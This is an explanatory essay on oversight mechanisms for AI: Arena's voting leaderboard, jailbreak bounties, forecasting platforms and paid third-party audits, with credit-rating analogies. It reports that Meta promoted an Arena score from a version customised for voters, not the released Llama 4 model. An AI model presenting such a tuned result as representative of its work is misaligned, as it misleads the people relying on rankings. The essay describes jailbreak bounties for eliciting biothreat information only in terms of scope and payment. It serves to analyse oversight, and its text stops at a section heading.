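# Trusting the bodies that decide outcomes in AI oversight

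## Who decides outcomes in AI oversight, and how can they fail?

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking what AI systems can do and whether the companies that build them keep their safety promises. Much of it relies on mechanisms in which some body decides an outcome, such as which of two models ranks higher, whether a reported flaw earns the advertised reward, whether a predicted event happened, or whether a developer met a safety standard. The operator is the body that runs such a mechanism and decides its outcomes, and each of these decisions is a ruling. An operator may be a company, a nonprofit, a group of voters or a government office.

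Other people act on rulings without repeating the work behind them. A buyer who picks the top-ranked model seldom reruns the tests, and an investor who reads a favourable audit report cannot interview the developer's engineers. This saves a lot of work, but when an operator gets something wrong, the people who relied on it often have no second measurement to compare with the first.

### The four settings

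A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by score. Some leaderboards give every model the same fixed set of test questions, while others have members of the public compare answers and vote. Arena, a company formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, runs the best-known voting leaderboard. A user reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the user learns which models they were only after voting.

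Companies often rely on leaderboard rankings when choosing a model, according to Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) in *The Trust Paradox*. Developers advertise high scores, which *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) attributes to the role of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in guiding which models are selected and deployed. Some researchers are warier. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer scientists and found deep distrust of the rankings, alongside continued use of them as a rough guide. Seven of the eight chose models mainly on the recommendation of peers, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Six were graduate students, and participants were recruited through one Canadian university and its contacts, so the interviews show that this attitude exists but give little indication of how common it is.

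A bounty is a standing offer of money for a report, usually of a flaw, that meets published terms. A prize rewards a solution to a set problem. AI companies offer bounties for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce material its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty program* pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a wide range of questions and draws out highly specific information about biological threats. A bounty's scope is the written limits on what it pays for. Outside researchers use the scope and past rulings to decide whether to risk weeks of unpaid work. The company uses the reports it accepts to repair its safeguards.

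Forecasting platforms collect predictions about future events, such as whether any model will pass a certain test before a certain date, and score the predictions afterwards. Some platforms award points for accuracy, while on prediction markets participants trade contracts that pay out if the event happens. A question normally names a resolution source, the page or body whose published result decides it. Researchers and officials read the resulting probabilities as estimates of how fast AI is advancing, and traders gain or lose money depending on the ruling. The resolution source for a question about AI may be a leaderboard, in which case a mistake by the leaderboard's operator carries over into the platform's rulings.

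An audit examines a developer's systems, practices or claims against a standard, and a third-party auditor is the outside body that carries it out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify the safety and security claims of the developers of the most capable systems, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They contrast this with current practice, where most outside assessments draw on public information and publicly available products. They expect users, policymakers, investors and insurers, none of whom can inspect a developer themselves, to act on the audit results.

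### Four powers

Deciding an outcome involves four separate powers: writing the rules, gathering the evidence, ruling, and paying the money or publishing the result. One body can hold all four, or several can divide them. The table shows the usual arrangement.

| Setting | Writes the rules | Gathers the evidence | Gives the ruling | Pays or publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting leaderboard (Arena) | Arena | Users, by voting on pairs that Arena selects | Arena, by computing scores | Arena |
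| Company bounty | The company | The outside researcher | The company | The company |
| Forecasting platform | The platform | The resolution source | Platform staff or, on some markets, holders of a digital token who vote | The platform |
| Audit of an AI developer | A standards body, or the developer and auditor by contract | The auditor, largely from material the developer supplies | The auditor | The developer pays the auditor and often influences what appears in public |

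Bounties concentrate power the most. The company whose product has the flaw writes the scope, judges the claim and pays for it, and the researcher has no formal say after submitting the evidence. Anthropic decides whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion", and sets the amount with an internal grading rubric. OpenAI also has discretion over whether to pay and how much, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek, which reported rewards of up to $7,500 for flaws that could lead to material harm. Flaws outside the listed categories may still qualify "on a case-by-case basis" under OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*.

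A voting leaderboard collects votes from a large crowd, but the operator decides which models the crowd compares, which limits how well the crowd can check the operator. Under the policy that Arena updated in April 2026, every comparison includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of comparisons involve only public models. Arena may show new and leading models more often, and it reweights the votes when computing scores to keep uneven exposure from skewing the result. It may also retire models from the comparisons, and it keeps a public list of those it has retired.

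Control over publication depends on whether a model is public. Once Arena starts testing a public model, its policy commits it to finish and release the score. A developer with an unreleased model can enter it under an anonymous label, receive the result privately, and withdraw the model before the test is complete. This is private testing, in which unreleased variants are scored without every score being published. The votes and arithmetic may be as sound as they are for public models, but the public sees only a selection of the results.

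In an audit, the developer pays the auditor who judges it, whereas a bounty operator pays the person who brings a claim. Brundage and colleagues add that developers who open their non-public information to assessors usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. An auditor may therefore have full control of the ruling but very little control over when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is published.

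### Failure, capture and rule change

An operator fails when it cannot reach a ruling, rules incompetently or cannot pay. Suppose a small nonprofit announces a $200,000 prize for software that finds hidden instructions in a model's training data. Two teams spend a year on the problem. The nonprofit's one large donor then withdraws, and the judges name a winner the nonprofit cannot pay. The operator has failed even though everyone acted in good faith and the judges may well have picked the right team.

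Capture means that the operator's rulings come to favour a party with a stake in them, with or without bad intent. For example, an audit firm might earn 60% of its revenue from one developer. Its staff know the developer's engineers well and have often heard their explanations. Over three years, without any manager telling them to, they fall into the habit of recording the developer's skipped safety tests as minor observations, while they record the same lapse at smaller clients as a breach. An outside reader who compared the reports might notice the difference before the firm did.

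A rule change here means that the operator alters the criteria, or its interpretation of them, after people have relied on them. For example, suppose forecasters are predicting whether a company will "release" a certain model before 1 July. For months, most of them assume that a preview for selected customers would count, and they put the chance at 80%. In June, the platform posts a note explaining that only general availability counts. The question's wording has not changed, but the 80% estimate was based on a broader definition of "release" than the one the platform will now apply.

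These categories overlap. An operator short of money may narrow a bounty's scope to owe less, and a new scoring formula may happen to suit the operator's largest customer. Changing the rules is not always wrong, since an operator that never revised them would be stuck with its early mistakes. An older version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* kept a public model in testing until it had 3,000 votes, or fewer if the margin of error was already small enough to separate it from its neighbours on the leaderboard. The 2026 policy sets a minimum of 1,000 votes and states that testing typically takes more. Arena has logged all such changes to its method in a public changelog since July 2025.

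What happens to work already under way usually matters most to participants. In 2026 OpenAI turned a public bounty for biological-risk jailbreaks into an ongoing private program, moved its focus to a newer model, GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* nonetheless kept the original scope for the older model, GPT-5.5, in force until testing ended on 27 July 2026, so a researcher halfway through an attempt could finish it under the same scope.

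### Telling error from bias and fraud

Outsiders see the ruling but rarely the reasoning behind it. A wrong ruling can come from an honest mistake, a bias the operator has not noticed in itself, or deliberate deceit, and the published result may look the same in all three cases.

Even honest operators have to make choices that can change a ranking. Sadeghi and colleagues cite studies in which replacing one standard rating formula with another put the models in a different order, using the same votes, and other work in which removing a tiny fraction of the votes changed which model came first. If one operator picks a formula on technical grounds and another picks the same formula because it puts a customer on top, they publish the same table.

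Bias is hard to detect from a small number of rulings. Suppose an operator decides ten close disputes involving one large sponsor, and a fair judge would be equally likely to rule either way in each. The fair judge would still side with the sponsor at least seven times with a probability of 176/1,024, or about 17%, so seven favourable rulings are weak evidence of bias. Seventy out of a hundred would be much stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce at least that many only about once in 25,000 tries. But an audit firm that issues a few opinions a year may never build up a record that long. Even a long record only rules out luck. If an operator's test questions happen to resemble one company's training material, the operator will repeatedly favour that company in good faith.

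Public information about audits often omits what readers would need to judge the results. Brundage and colleagues point out that public material rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. A clean report could therefore mean that the developer is safe, that the auditor missed a problem, or that the auditor found one and agreed to leave it out.

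Both sides of a dispute can accept the main facts and still describe them differently. In 2025 outside researchers charged that private testing on Arena distorted the contest by letting a few large developers try many variants and publish only the best score. In *Our response*, Arena did not deny that developers could test several variants, and planned to state that permission explicitly in its policy. It pointed out that it had had rules for testing before release since March 2024, and argued that the resulting selection bias was small and "vanishes rapidly".

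So a participant can trust a measurement and still have reason to distrust the operator. Measurement belongs mostly to the second power, gathering evidence, and an operator can misuse the other three without touching the evidence. For example, a researcher may have watched a jailbreak work fifty times, but the bounty pays only for new jailbreaks, and the researcher can't search the company's earlier reports to see whether this one is new. Arena has published its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the arithmetic on the released votes, but they can't check scores that Arena gave only to developers. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. A reader can accept every vote as genuine and still want to know which customers that money comes from.

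An honest operator can still publish a flawed test score. If a model has trained on the test questions, its score partly reflects memory. Researchers call this problem data contamination, and replacing the operator would not fix it.

These questions have become more pressing because six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed to this in a voluntary accord with the White House, which also has them meet regularly to establish AI safety standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies will therefore have much of the power to set the standards, as well as the power to hire their own auditors. The auditors have no deadline for finishing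 their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

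## When does an operator gain by ruling wrongly?

A developer that hires its own auditor can hire a different one next year. The auditor therefore risks losing the client if it reports a failure, and risks getting caught if it hides one. Comparing these two risks gives a rough test of whether the auditor is better off reporting honestly.

### The honesty condition

Suppose an auditor has concluded that a developer did not meet the standard. If the auditor reports this, it loses the client with probability q. The profit from keeping the client is M, so honesty has an expected cost of q × M. The auditor could instead issue a false pass and keep the client. With probability p somebody discovers the false pass, and the auditor then suffers a loss L, made up of fines, legal costs and business that other clients take elsewhere. The false pass has an expected cost of p × L. Honesty pays if

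p × L ≥ q × M

Suppose the client is worth $4 million in profit, an honest fail has a 50% chance of losing the client, and discovery of a false pass would cost the auditor $30 million. An honest fail then has an expected cost of $2 million. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a false pass has an expected cost of $1.5 million, so the auditor gains by lying. At 10%, that expected cost rises to $3 million, and the auditor does better by being honest. The two options break even when the chance of discovery is about 6.7%.

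Other operators face the same comparison with different quantities. For a company that runs a bounty, M is the reward it saves by refusing a valid claim. When token holders vote on how a forecast resolved, M is what a dishonest voter could win on the market, minus the cost of buying enough votes.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) derives a version of this condition for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In the model, a borrower sees its rating before deciding whether to pay to have it published. Nobody pays to publish a bad rating, so q equals 1. The agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee is larger than the expected loss from damage to its reputation. In the example above, setting q to 1 doubles the break-even chance of discovery to 13.3%.

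The formula leaves out professional ethics. Some auditors would refuse to sign a false report at any price, and staff at an audit firm may refuse even when its owners would agree. The formula accounts for legal duty only partly. Fines and lawsuits belong in L, but many people obey the law without working out their chances of getting caught.

Unconscious bias is harder to fit into the formula, because the formula describes an auditor who knows the right answer and decides whether to report it. An auditor who has gradually come to see a client's lapses as minor believes the report is honest, so a larger fine for lying has little effect. A second, independent measurement, called a back-check, can help with both lying and unconscious bias. Experimenters in Gujarat, India, used back-checks on pollution auditors.

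The formula also ignores the opposite error, failing a client that deserved to pass. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue or penalise American rating agencies over ratings that proved too generous, which amounts to raising L. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law. The odds of a false warning, meaning a low rating for a bond that did not default within a year, became 1.84 times as large. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which lowered a bond's price by 1.02% on average before the law and by 0.65% after it. Some of the extra false warnings could reflect the recovery from the 2007–2009 recession, since fewer weak firms default in better times, but the results were similar after adjusting for economic conditions. An AI auditor that faced heavy penalties for false passes and none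 for false alarms would have a similar reason to fail safe systems.

### Ratings shopping

Much of the evidence on judges paid by the parties they judge comes from credit ratings. Ratings run from AAA down to D, for default, and each step on the scale is called a notch. Ratings of BBB− or better count as investment grade, and regulations bar some insurers and other institutions from holding anything lower. Agencies originally charged the investors who used the ratings, but in the early 1970s they switched to charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. According to earlier work cited in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing the ratings.

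Published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. In *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled issuers who can see several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. Each agency's estimate is unbiased but noisy, so the best of several estimates tends to be too high.

Suppose a product deserves a score of 70 and each assessor is equally likely to score it 10 points too high or too low. One assessor's score will average 70. With two assessors, at least one gives an 80 three times out of four, so an issuer who publishes only the better score will average 75. With three assessors, the average is 77.5. Developers can gain much the same advantage by testing privately on a leaderboard.

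Inflation is greater when honest assessors disagree more. If their errors were 2 points rather than 10, choosing the better of two scores would add only 1 point. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings became inflated only in the 2000s, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. Raters were much more likely to disagree about the complicated mortgage securities of the boom years than about simple bonds. Judging whether an advanced AI system is safe is probably more like rating those securities, since the field has no long record of failures to calibrate a method against.

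Readers could correct for rating shopping if they knew how many ratings the issuer had looked at, but issuers don't have to disclose that. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market doesn't know which agencies saw a deal and were not hired.

When issuers shop for ratings, agencies also have a reason to become more lenient. Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, treated the market for rating commercial mortgage securities as a kind of auction, where each agency bids the standard it will require for a AAA rating. Published ratings are then biased both because issuers select the most favourable ones and because agencies lower their standards to be selected.

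### Does competition help?

Bolton and colleagues found reasons to doubt regulators' frequent hope that more competition would make ratings better. In their model, sophisticated investors allow for the agency's incentives, while trusting investors take ratings at face value. An issuer that gets a bad rating from a single honest agency has no good one to show the trusting investors, but with two honest agencies it may get one of each and publish only the good one. Over a wide range of conditions, this shopping for ratings does more harm than the extra information a second rating could provide does good.

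Competition has a less certain effect on whether each agency lies. Bolton and colleagues point out that a monopolist can gain more from a false rating, because a second good rating is worth less to an issuer than the first, so competing agencies can't charge as much. But a monopolist also has more future business to lose if investors catch it.

Becker and Milbourn studied the effect of competition using the rise of Fitch, which for decades had been much smaller than the two dominant rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its growth varied widely by industry. Between the first and second halves of the study period, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 30% to 36% in finance. Becker and Milbourn used this variation to test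 whether the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave between 1995 and 2006 changed more in industries where Fitch gained more share, controlling for fixed differences between industries and trends common to all of them.

They found that the two older agencies' ratings got worse in three ways.

| Measure | Change as Fitch's share rose |
|---|---|
| Level of ratings | Firms' ratings rose by 0.19 notches for a 14-point rise in Fitch's share, equivalent to a one-notch upgrade for about one firm in five |
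| Link between ratings and the interest investors demanded | Weakened by about a third between industries and years with a low Fitch share and those with a high one |
| Default within three years, firms below investment grade against firms at or above it | 7.7 times as likely where Fitch's share was 13%, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was 31% |

Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all publicly issued, taxable American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition made the agencies care less about their reputations. In the honesty condition, a strong rival raises q, because an unhappy client can switch to it, and lowers L, because the agency has less future profit to lose. Ratings also rose more among heavily indebted firms, which care most about their ratings.

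The size of these effects is uncertain. After adjusting for each firm's finances and its usual rating, the upgrade shrank to about one firm in nine and was only weakly significant. The default results come from just 186 defaults, 40 of them by firms rated investment grade three years earlier.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, challenged the finding on rating levels. An unmeasured feature of an industry might both attract Fitch and lead to higher ratings, so that Fitch's share and ratings would rise together without one causing the other. Becker and Milbourn had checked debt growth, profitability and the difficulty of predicting defaults for such a link and found none. But once Bae and colleagues controlled for unobservable industry effects, they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

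Evidence from outside the United States is closer to Becker and Milbourn's view. *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) found that S&P's ratings in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016 became stricter after its market share grew. The paper also covers Japan, where a local competitor, the Japan Credit Rating Agency, won recognition from American regulators in 2007. The global agencies' ratings of Japanese firms then became more generous relative to their ratings elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific. The Japanese case is somewhat unclear because the local agency's share fell from about 70% at the time of recognition to 60% afterwards, according to HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023).

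Stricter credit ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Hung and colleagues found that defaults in the United States fell while ratings became stricter, so some firms may have received worse ratings than they deserved.

Competition seems to have helped in insurance, where ratings of companies improved when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, which had been a monopoly. The difference from corporate bonds may be that adding a second judge does more good than adding a third, or that insurance ratings are aimed largely at consumers. On this evidence, competition among paid judges can't be relied on to make them honest, though the claim that it made corporate bond ratings worse is still in dispute.

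### When reputation is enough

The standard reply to these worries is that customers will soon stop paying for rulings from a judge known for false ones. Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, said "we are in a business where reputational capital is more important". In terms of the honesty condition, he was claiming that p × L is large.

This is most plausible when errors come to light quickly and the judge has many clients. If a testing firm certifies that a chatbot blocks a well-known jailbreak, anyone can try the jailbreak right away. Stock analysts also get fairly quick feedback because they make short-term predictions, and Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved analysts' work. But the investors who use analysts' recommendations also pay for them indirectly, so quick feedback may not be the only reason the work improved.

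Bond ratings take much longer to test because agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before they mature. Delay weakens the deterrent even when discovery is certain. If the $30 million loss in the earlier example came ten years later, an auditor who discounts future money at 8% a year would value it at about $13.9 million today. A 10% chance of discovery would no longer make honesty more profitable.

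Losing a reputation can also make a judge more lenient. In July 2011 S&P discovered inconsistencies in its method for rating "fusion" securities, which are backed by a mix of large and small commercial property loans. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was nearly complete, and the deal fell through. For more than a year afterwards, issuers did not hire S&P to rate such deals. *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) compares S&P's later ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same securities. S&P's ratings became 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher than its competitors', with the largest differences on big deals and for the most active issuers. The change did not appear in other kinds of commercial mortgage securities, where S&P had not been shut out.

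*Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) reports that S&P then won back some of its lost business. The comparison with other agencies doesn't establish whose ratings were right, but it fits the idea that an agency with little reputation left to lose will rate leniently to regain business. The issuers decided which agency to hire, and they had good reason to choose a lenient one.

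### A market with a handful of developers

Auditors of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, will often have very few clients and learn only slowly whether their rulings were right. An auditor could wrongly conclude that a model's safeguards would stop a terrorist from getting help with a biological weapon, and it might be years before anyone noticed, because so few people would ever try. Even after an attack, investigators would have to trace it to the model and then to the audit. If there were a 10% chance of an incident and a 30% chance of tracing it, the auditor would face only a 3% chance of discovery. Auditors' rulings on ordinary jailbreaks are tested much sooner, but a good record on those is weak evidence of how honestly the same firm rules on rare disasters.

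The number of clients matters because an auditor stays honest with each one largely for fear of losing the others. Suppose an auditor has n equally profitable clients and would lose all of them if someone exposed a false pass. Then L is n × M, and the honesty condition reduces to p ≥ q/n. The table keeps q at 0.5.

| The auditor's clients | Chance of discovery needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|
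| 100 equal clients | 0.5% |
| 20 equal clients | 2.5% |
| 6 equal clients | 8.3% |
| One client supplying 60% of profit | 30%, for rulings on that client |

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and few auditors are likely to win all six as clients. The table may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the remaining clients would leave a disgraced auditor. A developer that wants an easy pass might prefer such an auditor if investors and officials still accepted the auditor's reports.

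The mortgage securities market before 2008 was similarly concentrated. American regulators found that 12 arrangers brought 80% of the business in a sample of deals backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). Bolton and colleagues predict that ratings will be inflated more for such important customers. Structured products such as mortgage securities, the asset class that paid Moody's the most from 2000 to 2008, also had unusually high default rates at every rating level, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. By comparison, public bonds, which paid the least, defaulted much less often than their ratings implied. Fees can't explain the whole difference, because structured products were also harder to judge and a housing crash hit many of them at once.

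Some features of the AI market reduce an auditor's incentive to rule wrongly. If very few firms have the skills and security clearances to audit a frontier developer, a developer unhappy with one of them may have no alternative, which lowers q. Dropping an auditor straight after a bad report would also look suspicious if the public knew about it. And a firm that earns most of its money auditing banks or hospitals would put that business at risk by passing an unsafe AI model.

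Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay for a rating before they see it, and that every rating be disclosed. In AI audits, upfront payment would keep an auditor from losing this year's fee by reporting a failure, and disclosure would stop a developer from collecting several opinions and publishing only one. But if the same few developers need an audit every year, an auditor paid in advance still has a reason to rule in their favor, to win next year's contract.

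## Can a leaderboard be fair when the ranked companies fund it?

Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. Its private testing also lets developers shop for scores, much as bond issuers shop for ratings. How much this distorts the ranking depends partly on Arena's finances and how it turns votes into scores.

### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore fits its votes to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rate players in sports and online games. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the probability that model i beats model j depends only on the gap between their ratings:

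P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their comparisons, which Arena calls battles. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead should win 91%. Arena computes the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes at once.

The formula lets Arena rank two models that users have never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A should beat C about 76% of the time. This works only if a chain of battles connects every model to every other, users keep asking similar kinds of questions, and the votes behind each rating are a fair sample.

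### The charges and Arena's replies

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that Arena broke all of these conditions in ways that favored a few large companies. The paper drew on about 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this. Cohere began asking Arena questions in November 2024, after noticing that users seemed to see one of its models unusually rarely. A competitor has a motive to find fault, but someone without models on the platform could not have gathered much of this evidence.

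The best-known finding concerns private testing. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected thousands of battles and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misreport who made them, but Arena did not contest them in its reply.

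Arena rejected the charge of favoritism, saying that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for and that large companies submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is a fair answer to the claim that Arena turned small developers away. But a developer that didn't know it could test several variants was unlikely to do so, and Arena's written policy did not spell out that permission until after the paper appeared.

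Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena distributed its data. In every battle, Arena sends a real user's question to two models, and a developer that hosts its own model sees all the questions sent to it. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers often had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving their models. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. In contrast, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open-source licenses received a combined 8.9%.

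Arena countered that open models made up 40.9% of the total, and that a figure of 8.8% had left out well-known open-weight models such as Llama. The dispute was mostly over what counts as open. The paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in as many as 34% of battles on its busiest day, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. Arena said it favors the best models, whoever makes them, to improve the user experience. Reweighting the votes can correct the ratings, but the leading developers still collect the most questions.

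To see whether such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small language model that differed only in the share of training material taken from Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena, and an AI model compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112% overall. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, where the two copies trained on Arena data scored 64.4% and 65.9%, slightly below the 66.5% of the copy trained without it.

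Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has no human voters and isn't the live leaderboard, so nobody should read the 112% as a gain on Arena itself. Arena is right about the size of the effect, but the direction probably carries over, since ArenaHard ranks models in nearly the same order as Arena's voters do. Also, 7.3% of the questions users asked in December 2024 turned up word for word in January 2025.

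The last charge was that Arena had quietly stopped, or almost stopped, showing 205 of the 243 public models, while its code listed only 47 as retired. It had retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones. Retirement can distort a ranking because the questions change over time. Russian questions, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was retired in 2023 never gets credit for that skill, and its old results still affect the ratings of the models it was compared with.

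Singh and colleagues simulated four models playing 2,000 battles while the mix of questions shifted, and found that retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how much it has happened on Arena. Arena conceded the point about openness and promised to mark retired models. LMArena (2025) set 15 June 2025 as the start of a public list.

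### How much is luck worth?

The sharpest disagreement was over how many points a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing one. Part of the answer depends on how much ratings vary by chance. After 3,000 votes in even matches, a model's observed win rate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.5/√3,000, or about 0.9 percentage points. Near an even match, one rating point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of win rate, so the rating has a standard error of about 6 points.

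If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, the highest score will on average be about 2 standard errors too high, or roughly 13 points. With 50 variants, it will be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. This gain grows slowly with the number of variants and much faster if each variant gets fewer votes, as it may under Arena's current minimum of 1,000.

| Equally good variants tested | Average gain from luck, 3,000 votes each | Average gain from luck, 1,000 votes each |
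|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 25 points |

Arena's estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, so it was roughly right about the effect of luck. Thirteen undeserved points raise a model's expected win rate against an equally good model from 50% to only about 52%, but they can still move it up several places where scores are close.

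The gain from luck also shrinks as votes accumulate. If a lucky variant starts with 3,000 votes and Arena adds 3,000 new ones, about half of the 13 points will disappear. After 27,000 new votes, only about one point will be left. But developers advertise their scores at launch, when the error is largest.

Singh and colleagues gave much larger figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 in the body of the paper. Both figures come from simulations, but they are inconsistent because the first requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second only about 27. Arena was right to object that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily.

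The experiment on the live site is better evidence. Cohere entered the same small model twice under different labels, and the two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped. They were around 20 points either way, and chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. So the test shows how noisy the scores are, which neither side really disputes.

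Cohere also entered two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of 38 points would occur only about 3% of the time. The researchers were reporting the most extreme results they had found, so this is weaker evidence than a 3% chance would normally be, but Arena's voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

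Most of the dispute is about this possibility. If the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top scorer will beat the average variant by about 42 points, of which 38 are real and 4 are luck. Arena regards those 38 points as the leaderboard working as intended, because it has helped a developer find the version people like best. Singh and colleagues consider them an unfair advantage, because a competitor that enters one model chosen without Arena's help gets none of them. Their paper includes a simulation in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one this way.

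Both descriptions are accurate. The 38 points reflect a real preference among Arena's users for one released product over another, so new votes would not remove them. But readers who use the ranking to judge which company builds more capable models should discount them, because they partly measure how many attempts each company made.

### The Llama 4 episode

The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 private variants before making one model public in second place. The argument that such selection helps users holds only if the developer releases the version it tested. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score that came from an experimental version customized to appeal to human voters. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

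Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so people could see what voters liked. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized, and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd, according to TechCrunch.

Arena's votes were genuine in both cases, but the scores did not reliably reflect the products. Arena's rules had relied on the developer's good faith to ensure that they did. The rules are now stricter for a developer that wants a score published at launch while its model is available only on Arena. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks.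 If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's later policy, as set out in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's later policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants, and allow no withdrawals | Not adopted. Developers get the results of unreleased models privately and can withdraw a model during testing |
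| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time for each provider | No stated cap. Developers may test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena reserves the right to retire models and gives examples of reasons |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Partly adopted. Public models usually have an equal chance of selection, with exceptions, and Arena reweights the votes |
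| List every model removed | Adopted |

Arena also began to warn readers about scores that selection may have inflated. In May 2025 it said it would mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and would remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has tagged as "preliminary" any model that a developer tested anonymously and then released. The newer rule applies whether a developer tested three variants or 27, but it removes the tag after "enough" votes instead of 2,000. Readers still don't learn how many variants the developer tried, which they would need to know to correct for luck.

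Arena's written promises about sharing data became weaker. In its May 2025 policy, Arena said that from July it would share every vote behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, so that others could reproduce the ranking. In its April 2026 policy, it says only that it releases a fraction of the data it collects. That fraction could still include every public vote, since the questions and answers make up most of the data, but Arena no longer commits to this.

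### Style control

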